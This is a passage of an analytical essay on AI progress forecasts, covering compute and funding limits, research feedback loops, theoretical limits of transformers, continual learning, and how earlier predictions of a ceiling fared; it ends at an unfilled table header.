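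A single slope accounted for most of the variation in the 30 data points, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit). The trend levelled off somewhat at the top. Part of the reason may be that Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model short of data for its size. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949, but some of the levelling remained. The researchers don't consider the test decisive. Both model families also date from 2024, before developers put large amounts of computation into reinforcement learning, so the test can't show whether $\gamma$ is the same for the models that produced the recent doublings.

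The equations also leave out research staff. If we add them and assume OpenAI's headcount grows 1.6-fold a year however fast its compute grows, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that research staff roughly triple each year, which would reduce the cut to a little over a third. This is still a large slowdown, and a company that can't afford more chips may also hire more slowly.

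### How long the delay would be

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future computing power from OpenAI's internal spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. With this slowdown, their model forecasts that AI will complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is about seven years.

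A slowdown delays the higher-reliability milestone more because it comes later. If growth drops to half its old rate in 2028, milestones due before then aren't delayed, one due in 2029 arrives a year late, and one due in 2031 arrives three years late.

METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 gives a newer starting point of 16 hours. Reaching a working month of 167 hours from there takes about 3.4 doublings. The table shows how many months this would take at three of the doubling times fitted to METR's series, with compute growth either unchanged or halved from the start.

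| Doubling time | Compute growth unchanged | Compute growth halved |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 months | 47 months |
| 131 days | 15 months | 29 months |
| 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |

Whitfill and colleagues used the seven-month rate, which now looks too slow. At either of the faster rates, models reach one-month tasks in 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's 2025 projections begins, so the projected four-year delay disappears. OpenAI has since raised its spending plans, which would postpone the slowdown or make it milder if the company can find the money.

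The bend in the data would push the dates later. When Whitfill and colleagues let $\gamma$ fall as computation grows, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven. That version seems too pessimistic so far, since Mythos Preview already had a time horizon of 16 hours or more, but a bend could still appear later. If Kokotajlo is right that the faster doubling times are temporary, the seven-month doubling time would better predict future progress.

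### Limits on chips, power and money

Epoch AI has published arguments for and against the view that compute growth will last. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues examined the limits set by electric power, chip production, data, and communication delays inside very large clusters. They judged that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the tightest limit.

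A year later, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that investors won't pay for growth that fast. Nobody knows how well the next thousandfold increase will pay, so investors would rather fund it in steps and check the returns after each one. Each larger step also takes longer. A company can rent up to about $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, and buying chips takes around six months. A data centre costing a few billion dollars takes one or two years. At around $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four or five years to build.

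The article's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025 and was expanding it 2.2-fold a year, a rate that would take it to $1 trillion around 2030. Longer lead times would push that to around 2035. The delay reaches five years over less than two tenfold increases because the extra time accumulates. A 2.2-fold step is about a third of a tenfold increase, so each step takes about four months longer than the one before. After five steps, the extra months are 4 + 8 + 12 + 16 + 20, or five years in all. Another passage in the article gives eight months per tenfold increase, which would make the delay a little over three years.

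Both of Epoch's arguments can be right, because a training run can be physically possible even if no one is willing to pay for it on schedule. Lead times also limit a company's total stock of chips more directly than they limit its largest training run. In 2025 Epoch thought developers could keep increasing training computation fivefold a year for another year or two by using a bigger share of their chips for training. They had room to do this, since by one estimate only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. But in Whitfill's equations, algorithmic progress comes from experiments, so moving chips away from experiments slows it.

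Training compute has also grown because training runs have become longer, which can't continue. Epoch AI finds that training time for leading LLMs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of total scaling since 2018. A run longer than about nine months stops making economic sense, because a competitor who starts later gets better chips and algorithms. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027, and would then need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

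Funding is harder to predict than construction times. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* pointed out that Nvidia's revenue had been rising by a roughly constant amount each quarter since early 2023, and that revenue growth this fast usually slows as companies get bigger. Nvidia's revenue has since risen well above that trend, and in August 2026 the company reported quarterly revenue 106% higher than a year earlier. Growth in total capacity shows little sign of slowing either. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. But chips that came online in 2026 reflect investment decisions made a year or more before, so these figures wouldn't yet show investors becoming more cautious.

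### Ord's argument about cost

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks developers are running out of efficient ways to turn computing power into ability. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Giving the model 100 times more computation at run time raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from run-time computation would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

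Developers at first spent so little on reinforcement learning that a tenfold increase might raise total training cost only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. xAI indicated in July 2025 that Grok 4 had reached that point. Ord estimates that a gain comparable to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning, which is out of reach. That leaves run-time reasoning, which a company has to pay for every time someone uses the model.

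Two months later, Ord made a related argument about METR's trend in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, which used a METR chart to estimate what AI agents cost per hour of human work replaced. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, about the same as a human engineer, on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its ability. If costs rise faster than horizons, a task could become affordable a good deal later than the date when it becomes possible on METR's trend. Ord is careful about this evidence, which covers few models and may overstate OpenAI's prices.

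In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agreed that run-time costs can be high when an ability first appears, but argued that they don't stay high, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December, at about a third of the cost. At these rates, an AI that costs ten times as much as a human would match the human's price in 12 to 17 months, which would delay economic effects, but not by decades. Epoch also considers Ord's figure of 10,000 shaky, because it comes from a few points on charts without numbers on one axis, and because better reinforcement-learning methods can more than double the slope.

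The evidence on agents' costs now also counts against Ord. An analysis from Redwood Research finds that the cost of successive leading models at their 50% horizon has not risen relative to a human's. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons doubled about every three months. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that rising total cost can mislead because a longer task uses more computation, just as it takes more of a person's time. Only a rise in cost relative to a human's would suggest that developers were getting longer horizons by spending more.

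Ord's broader prediction is hard to test because AI companies rarely disclose how much computation they spend on reinforcement learning. In October 2025 he thought a further tenfold increase might bring one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, and that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Progress through 2026 therefore doesn't refute him, although someone who thought this scaling was nearly exhausted would probably not have predicted how fast horizons grew in the six months after he wrote that.

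### Why the years before 2030 get extra weight

If compute growth is fast now and likely to slow around 2030, transformative AI is more likely to arrive in any one year before then than in any one year after. Suppose the effective compute required is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next eight tenfold increases. At 13-fold growth a year, the starting rate in Kwa's model, effective compute goes through about 1.1 tenfold increases annually, which gives each year a 14% chance of being the year of arrival. The four years from 2027 to 2030 therefore hold 56% of the probability. If the number of tenfold increases per year then halves, the chance falls to 7% a year, and the remaining 44% is spread over more than six years instead of about three.

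Expecting compute growth to slow moves probability from the early 2030s to later years, without making transformative AI before 2030 any more likely. The resulting distribution rises steeply and has a long tail, which is roughly the shape of Lifland's December 2025 distribution. A forecaster who reaches 2031 without transformative AI should expect a longer wait than if compute had kept growing at its earlier rate. This reasoning assumes that enough effective compute would produce transformative AI. Someone who doubts that has no particular reason to favour the years before 2030.

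### Whether AI research can escape the limit

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately leave out a research feedback loop that could run without more chips. In their equations, only experiments improve algorithms, so adding a million AI researchers without adding computing power would not speed up algorithmic progress. By contrast, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) put about 60% on AI compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year once it can fully replace human researchers, even with a fixed supply of chips.

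Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the loop would have to be to sustain an acceleration with no growth in staff or chips. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On their figures, making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. The loop would sustain itself if those 6.5 points raised research productivity enough to produce another 2.7-fold improvement just as quickly, which requires about 15% more productivity per point. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9% per point, and rising. This puts the strength of the loop at about 0.6, where 1 would be self-sustaining.

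A loop of strength 0.6 speeds up progress, but progress still depends on computing power. Each improvement leads to a further 0.6 of an improvement, which leads to 0.36 more, and so on, for a total of $1/(1-0.6)$, or 2.5 times the original push from chips and staff. If growth in chips and staff halves, the resulting progress halves too, so Whitfill's proportional result holds once the effects have worked through. It fails if the loop gets stronger at the same time. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the multiplier from 2.5 to 5, which is enough to cancel out the halving.

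The 0.6 is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. That figure would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. Tenfold is probably too high, because combined with their other numbers it implies that the index should have risen much faster than it did. The threshold could also be higher than 15%. They assume that research effort triples each year, but if it is growing much faster, each unit of effort is achieving less than they estimate. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

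Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* concluded in September 2026 that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The central figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's case, which includes diminishing returns to research and the lack of visible acceleration. It also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has been getting more expensive and that ideas are probably getting harder to find.

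METR's November report on Anthropic weakens the claim that nothing has accelerated. Naam could assess only public models, and Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that one could argue from those alone that the rate of progress hadn't changed. The case for acceleration depends on the unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI. That is about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over the earlier rate, in line with the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated.

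A 1.7-fold speed-up implies a loop strength of at least about 0.4, because $1/(1-0.4)$ is about 1.7. The strength could be much higher if the full effects haven't appeared yet, so the speed-up is consistent with both Cunningham's 0.6 and a loop that is already self-sustaining. The speed-up is hard to reconcile with Naam's estimate, which implies a strength between 0.1 and 0.2.

The speed-up is also some evidence against Whitfill's equations, since METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. But the equations also include computing power for experiments, which METR's published finding doesn't cover. They could still be right if Anthropic's computing power for experiments grew faster over the same period.

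Anthropic's automation index measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads. In September, the company reported a share of 26% for August 2026, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. Even if people had stopped doing that 26% altogether, each remaining task would get only about 1.35 times as much human labour. Most of the speed-up must therefore come from AI helping with work that people still lead, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR. In informal polls, staff also estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, and even if all researchers worked 12 times as fast, they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

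How long AI research would have to wait for compute depends on whether AI labour can substitute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, with inconclusive results. Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expects agents to do better where testing an idea takes little compute, as with prompts and the software around a model, than in pretraining, where it takes a long and expensive run to find out whether a change works at scale.

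This unevenness could produce a burst of progress that fades. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that a model needs equally, with AI improving only one of them. If both start at the same cost, making the improved one free only halves the total, and progress then stops until the other improves. AI could also become very good at optimizing algorithms without improving as much at work that is harder to check, in which case research would speed up much more than the wider economy.

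There is also a slower loop, in which more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, extends this loop to the whole economy, where AI would also speed up other technologies and the production of goods. If money limits compute growth, this loop could loosen the limit, though compute growth would still have to wait for power plants and chip factories to be built.

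In a July note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that they didn't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's investigators at Anthropic saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but they weren't confident, having changed their minds several times during the assessment. Their outlook also ends in late 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's 2025 projections would begin.

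## Arguments that the current approach is limited

More chips and money won't help if today's models can't do something that a forecast milestone requires. Several such gaps may well exist, but each changes a forecast only if the milestone depends on the missing ability. A system that could never learn to drive from 50 hours of practice might still write all of an AI company's code. Automating AI research requires a narrower set of abilities than transforming the economy does, and it isn't obvious that either requires a machine that learns the way people do.

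### What a transformer can work out in one pass

The most rigorous arguments concern a single pass through the network, the computation that produces one token. Each pass goes through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. A longer input therefore gets more computation but not more sequential steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) summarises earlier proofs that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that a circuit of simple gates can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input. If some standard but unproven conjectures hold, TC⁰ excludes tasks that look easy, such as telling whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets.

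*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) includes a proof about an even simpler task. The links of two chains of names, in which Ana points to Ben, Ben points to Cho and so on, are shuffled into one list, and the transformer has to find the name at the end of Ana's chain. Under one of those conjectures, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this in one pass for chains of every length. The number of layers has to grow with the chain, but it could grow slowly if the network worked out where each name leads after two links, then four, then eight. Ten such layers would cover about a thousand links, so the proof doesn't rule out much for chains of everyday length.

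If the model can write "Ana, Ben, Cho" and keep going, the difficulty disappears, because each new name takes only one lookup. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the class of solvable problems grows with the number of written steps, for an input of length $n$:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
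| Proportional to n | At least everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last two rows rely on a construction in which $t$ written steps reproduce $t$ steps of a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer. Polynomial time covers most of what people use computers for. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of steps makes more problems solvable, so in principle there is no point at which more reasoning stops helping.

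These results show that suitable parameters exist, under slightly idealised assumptions about the network, but not that training will find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) partly addresses this, as does the main result of *Outcome-Based RL*, though that result holds only with the right training data. Experiments also suggest that written steps can help. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 test in which a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of a set of school maths problems with written working, but only 5.2% after being trained to answer without it. In the paper's own tests, written steps helped only on problems that have to be solved in sequence.

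The proofs rule out a model that answers arbitrarily long sequential problems without writing out intermediate steps. They don't rule out a system that reasons at length, although the amount of computation required might still limit it. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for the street map takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the input length, or around 100 million for an input of 10,000 tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, point out that the theory allows inputs of any length, whereas a real model has a fixed context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. A model with tools would avoid most of this by writing a ten-line program to search the map. None of the usual milestones requires a model to search the map in one pass.

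### Learning after training has ended

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects that LLMs learn from what people have written and not from the consequences of their own actions, and that they stop learning once in use. Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* gives a more detailed version of the objection, in which the one-pass limit is central.

Byrnes uses "real" continual learning to mean a process that keeps changing a system's parameters, so that the system can build new concepts on ones it already has. His examples are DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learning from a million games against itself, and a person learning over 20 years in a new career. Notes and longer context windows help a model keep track of information, but he doesn't think they can produce new understanding.

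Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which an LLM is trained on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked to extend the subject. He predicts that it would fail. The concepts build on one another, since understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A student's brain changes as she reads, so she can use last week's concepts when she starts today's chapter. An LLM begins every pass with the same parameters and has to rebuild all the concepts from the text within a fixed number of layers. On this view, its written reasoning doesn't help, because it only adds more text for the model to interpret with those same parameters.

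One commenter replied that written tokens feed the result of a full pass back into the first layer. The commenter argued that a model could write explanations suited to itself, notice when they don't work and try others, and that reinforcement learning could reward it for doing this well. Byrnes answered that no text could explain eigenvectors to such a model within one pass.

Nobody has tested this prediction. Byrnes would be wrong in the strict mathematical sense, because a transformer with enough written steps can carry out any polynomial-time procedure, including a learning algorithm with every parameter update written out as text. He accepts this but considers it trivial, since the model would be following the procedure without understanding anything. It would also take an impractical amount of computation. The disagreement is over whether training can produce a working method that needs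 far less computation, and theorems about what a transformer can express don't settle that.

The experimental evidence in the discussion was weak. Another commenter cited a paper in which a transformer, trained on records of a different AI learning a task, appeared to have picked up the ability to learn. Byrnes suggested an easy way to check this, which was to cut off the records before the other AI reached its best performance and see whether the transformer went on to perform better than anything in them. The commenter eventually agreed that the graph he had relied on didn't show such an improvement.

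A third objection was that the same argument, made ten years ago, would have ruled out AI doing tasks that take a person eight hours, because those involve some learning too. Byrnes thinks such tasks don't involve learning, at least for someone who has already read two billion lines of code. He may be right, but by that standard almost any success could count as recombining old knowledge. Only a task that needs concepts absent from the training data would test his claim.

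Byrnes's argument, even if right, applies only to models with frozen parameters, and he asks readers not to conclude from it that LLMs can't scale to superintelligence. His strongest case is a data centre full of AIs that are sealed off for the equivalent of 100 years and must invent whole new fields on their own. In the actual economy, by contrast, developers release new models every few months, and each can train on whatever people and earlier models have discovered since the last one. This slower kind of learning might therefore be enough for transformative AI, though not for a machine that learns as a person does.

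AI research probably needs even less. The commenter who defended written reasoning also pointed out that statistics, deep learning and performance engineering already have well-developed concepts, and that many improvements don't require new ones. This seems right for the next few years of work on the current approach, but it is less convincing if further progress requires an idea as new as linear algebra once was.

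### Attempts to add continual learning

The obvious fix is to keep training the model while people use it. The traditional worry is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material ruins what a network learned before. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that larger models and broad pretraining have made forgetting much less serious. Developers already train LLMs in several stages on very different material, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out what the model learned in the one before.

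*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* continued the pretraining of Llama-type models on 100 billion tokens in each of several languages. It tested replay, which mixes old text in with the new, and gradient alignment, which favours parameter changes that suit both the old and new text. Each method made learning more stable without forgetting, in both small and larger models.

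Other methods try to move what a model has read into its parameters. In context distillation, developers train the model to respond without a document as it would with the document in its context. In February 2026, the research company Sakana AI published a faster method called Doc-to-LoRA. A second network reads a document and produces a small set of extra parameters for the LLM, which avoids a separate round of training. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has updated its model from users' sessions as often as every five hours.

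*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that recent research of this kind suggests the problem may be closer to a solution than people assume. It holds that current models have an enormous memory in their parameters and another in their context window, and lack only a way to move knowledge from one to the other. If that is all they lack, a fairly modest technical advance could remove the limit with little warning.

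Byrnes says Doc-to-LoRA isn't what he means by real continual learning, and he has a point, because absorbing a document that someone else wrote is much easier than working out what it should say. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* also finds models weakest at cumulative learning, where each thing learned makes the next easier to learn, as when a mathematician who already knows hundreds of concepts picks up another. But it adds that continual learning isn't obviously necessary for any particular goal. A model can find something new in a field even if it learns the field less efficiently than a mathematician does.

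### Learning from little data

A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 8,000 years to get through the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla. There is a similar gap in driving. One Transformer writer, who covered sceptics of scaling, got a Florida driving licence after 50 hours of supervised practice. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo has had over 130,000 times as much real practice. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the writer had already spent years learning to see and move, and Waymo didn't necessarily need all those miles to drive well.

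The best reply to the argument that AI systems need too much data is that they can share what they learn. If an AI needs a thousand times as much practice as a person but a million copies then use the skill, the practice per copy is a thousandth of a person's. Poor data efficiency therefore mostly makes training more expensive, except where more practice isn't available. A model can attempt millions of programming problems that a computer checks automatically, but it can't practise ten-year corporate strategy that way because each attempt takes ten years.

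In AI research, small experiments are cheap and plentiful, but very large training runs are rare, so a model that learns slowly from examples might stay bad at judging which large run to try. Human researchers haven't seen many of these runs either, which narrows their advantage over the model. The wider economy has many more jobs in which feedback is slow or private, or in which mistakes injure people. Poor data efficiency could therefore delay transformative AI considerably while barely affecting the automation of coding.

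### Having a skill and being able to acquire one

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it got. A system can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data, so being good at chess is not evidence that it could learn another game. Even a model with every skill that exists today might cope badly when the world changes.

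However, an employer who needs contracts checked pays for that skill, whether or not the checker could learn an unrelated one. The distinction between having skills and being able to learn new ones also blurs when the stored skills include general methods for solving unfamiliar problems, such as trying something, checking the result and trying again.

Chollet's point matters more the faster the work changes and the less often developers retrain the model. If they retrain it every six months, it only has to handle six months of change. AI research changes unusually fast, which strengthens Chollet's point, but the companies doing the research also control the retraining. A lasting ability to handle real novelty is part of the definition of human-like intelligence. It also matters more for running an economy without people than for AI research, because nobody would be there to notice that the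 training data was out of date.

### Accumulating errors and missing world models

LeCun's best-known argument is a piece of arithmetic. An LLM writes one token at a time, and any token might take the answer off course. If this happens with probability $e$ at each token and the model can never recover, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens stays on course is

$$P(\text{on course}) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 0.1%, this is 37% after 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% after 10,000.

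Even on these assumptions, the formula doesn't set a fixed limit on the length of answers. Half of all answers stay on course up to a length of about $0.69/e$, so halving the error rate $e$ doubles that length. If METR's tasks worked this way, the rise from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview would mean that errors per minute of work had fallen by a factor of about 270, which looks like ordinary progress.

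The assumption that models never recover is also wrong. Suppose a model that has gone off course gets back on course with probability $r$ at each token. In the long run, it is on course $r/(e+r)$ of the time. If $r$ is 1% and $e$ is still 0.1%, that is 91%, however long the answer. Reasoning models correct themselves, and coding agents find mistakes by running tests. LeCun's argument still has some merit when nothing reveals the mistake, as in a long piece of strategic or scientific judgment. This fits METR's recent finding that models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment, though people also go wrong for years when nobody checks their work.

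LeCun's objection about world models is harder to answer with arithmetic. A world model predicts the results of an action, so that an agent can compare plans before acting. LeCun doubts that predicting text can produce a good one, and prefers JEPA, a design that predicts a compressed description of what comes next and leaves out irrelevant detail. Transformer reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2, Meta's version of the design, moved objects it had never seen before on command. So far, this kind of planning works only for short, specific tasks. LeCun hopes to extend it to abstract goals, such as entering a new market, which an agent has to break into steps.

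Transformer's article also accepts that LLMs have had to build complex internal representations of language to predict text as well as they do. Whether these representations are good enough for planning probably varies by subject. Code is text, and its consequences are easy to observe by running it, so success on long programming tasks suggests that models understand software well enough to plan in it. That success is little evidence that they know what happens in the physical world, such as when someone drops a tray of glasses. A poor model of the physical world would hold back robots, and therefore any version of transformative AI that includes building and running factories. It would hold back AI research less, because that work takes place mostly in code and text, and people can look after the hardware for a while.

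### Which limits might bind on AI research

Daniel Kokotajlo dismisses most of these limits. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he wrote that deep learning has broken through the wall it was said to have hit. He takes two limits seriously, continual learning and data efficiency. He saw some progress on them but wouldn't have been very surprised to learn that it covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level. He also thought the remaining progress could plausibly take only a few years.

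He doubts that AI research needs either high data efficiency or continual learning, because an AI company may be able to work around the lack of both. It could make up for poor data efficiency by training on the experience of all its deployed agents. It could make up for missing continual learning with very large collections of notes, regular parameter updates, and reinforcement-learning tasks built quickly for whatever the model needs to learn next.

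The weak point in his view is that inventing continual learning is itself AI research. If it needs the sort of concept-building that Byrnes thinks LLMs can't do, people would have to do that part, and full automation would have to wait for them. AI would still help them a great deal, as in the version of Kwa's model where automation stops at 95%, so AI research might not stay just short of full automation for long.

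## How earlier predictions of a ceiling have turned out

Few predictions of a ceiling can be checked, because few sceptics have named both a test and a date. Thane Ruthenis (2025) was more specific than most in *A Bear Case*. In March 2025, shortly after GPT-4.5 had reportedly fallen short of OpenAI's own hopes, he predicted that no known way of improving LLMs would lead to AGI. He also made several narrower, testable claims.

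### Scoring the bear case

Ruthenis expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. He was thinking of a model with about 100 times GPT-4's training computation, and he suspected that OpenAI would instead give the name to a combination of its existing products. That was a good guess. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the forecaster Peter Wildeford called the model a small step for intelligence in the subtitle of *GPT-5*, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought it probably didn't use a much better pretrained model. Ruthenis also expected only subtle improvements and "meaningless benchmark jumps" from GPT-5.5 and GPT-6. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, made very large benchmark jumps, so whether he was right about GPT-6 depends on whether those jumps were meaningless.

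He was too optimistic about AI in one area of mathematics. He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, though he allowed that it might take years, and they didn't beat its hardest part until September 2026. He didn't expect longer reasoning to lead to mathematics being "solved", and said that if it did, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. Mathematics isn't solved, but a panel of experts convened by Stanford now lists it among the fields that AI is already transforming, which gives anyone still relying on his forecast reason to worry that this exception could apply.

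Ruthenis has so far been most wrong about long tasks. He thought LLMs were still as bad at staying on target as in the days of GPT-3.5, and that scaling was helping very little. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models he had in mind, and Claude Mythos Preview a year later, time horizons on METR's tasks grew at least 16-fold. Ruthenis had already objected that METR's tasks are unrealistically tidy, and Naam's comparison with research inside AI companies gives that objection some support. He may therefore still be right about messier work, even though he was wrong about the tasks METR measures.

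The claim that has held up best is that reinforcement learning won't generalize much beyond tasks whose results are easy to check. METR's November update reported weakness on tasks that call for judgment, which gives the claim some support, but the weakness was milder than predicted.

His main prediction, that LLMs will be only useful tools into the 2030s, can't be confirmed yet. He also expected the probability of other views to "evaporate" by the end of 2025, but it didn't. Several readers who commented at the time gave his overall view a 60% to 80% chance of being right, while by November 2026 Lifland and colleagues expected superhuman AI researchers within about a year.

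One reader complained that the observations Ruthenis said would change his mind were so demanding that an AI which met them would practically be AGI already. Another defended the list, arguing that a careful sceptic should ask for a lot because people have often assumed that a task such as chess required general intelligence and then watched a narrow program do it. This reader accepted that nobody who uses such a list would get much warning.

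### Predictions without dates

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, predicted in 2022 that scaling would not bring AGI. He points out in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* that it hasn't. That is true but only weak evidence for his view, because only the arrival of AGI could have proved him wrong, and hardly anyone in 2022 was certain it would arrive by 2026. Someone who gave his view a 50% chance, and thought there was a 10% chance of AGI by now if he was wrong, should now give his view about 53%. Developers also haven't tested scaling alone, since they added other methods to pretraining.

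Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would bet that there is another architecture to find, as big an improvement on the transformer as the transformer was on LSTMs, an older kind of network. Marcus thinks this means Altman now agrees with him. But Altman can believe that a better architecture exists without believing that the current one will fail, and he seems to expect today's AI to help find it.

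The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* makes a prediction that can't be checked for three more years, but one of its reasons has held up poorly. It judged the improvements from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to o3-mini to be only moderate and concluded that progress was slow and incremental, but progress since then has been hard to describe that way.

### Fast predictions that missed

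Greenblatt began 2025 thinking that very fast progress was plausible, perhaps fast enough for models to reach an 8-hour horizon on METR's tasks by August. GPT-5 reached about 3.5 hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reviewed what he had got wrong. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

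He still took progress in 2025 as evidence against the idea that AI had reached the top of an S-shaped curve soon after GPT-4. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024, so progress was a little faster than before, though slower than he had thought possible.

The correction now looks worse than the original expectation. Greenblatt predicted that horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5, that rate gives a horizon of eight and a half hours by March 2026, when METR measured Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. He also thought models were unlikely to complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028, because horizons would have to double every 96 days. Five months after his forecast, METR's new task suite gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, though at 50% reliability. A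 reader had reasonably asked whether he was reading too much into one model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run.

Anthropic made a bolder prediction in its March 2025 advice to the US government, quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* The company forecast "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, defined partly as intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The deadline is a few months away, and by Anthropic's count Claude led only 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. The forecast will probably be wrong, but if such a system arrives in 2028, a ceiling won't have been the reason.

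### Benchmarks built to expose a limit

Some tests exist because their designers thought scaling would not solve them. The ARC-AGI series grew out of Chollet's distinction between having skills and acquiring them. ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025, consists of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, while the best AI systems at the time scored in single digits.

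ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games.

FrontierMath Tier 4 tests research-level mathematics at the edge of what specialists can do. Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, each with a definite answer that a computer can check.

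| Test | Best score at launch | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
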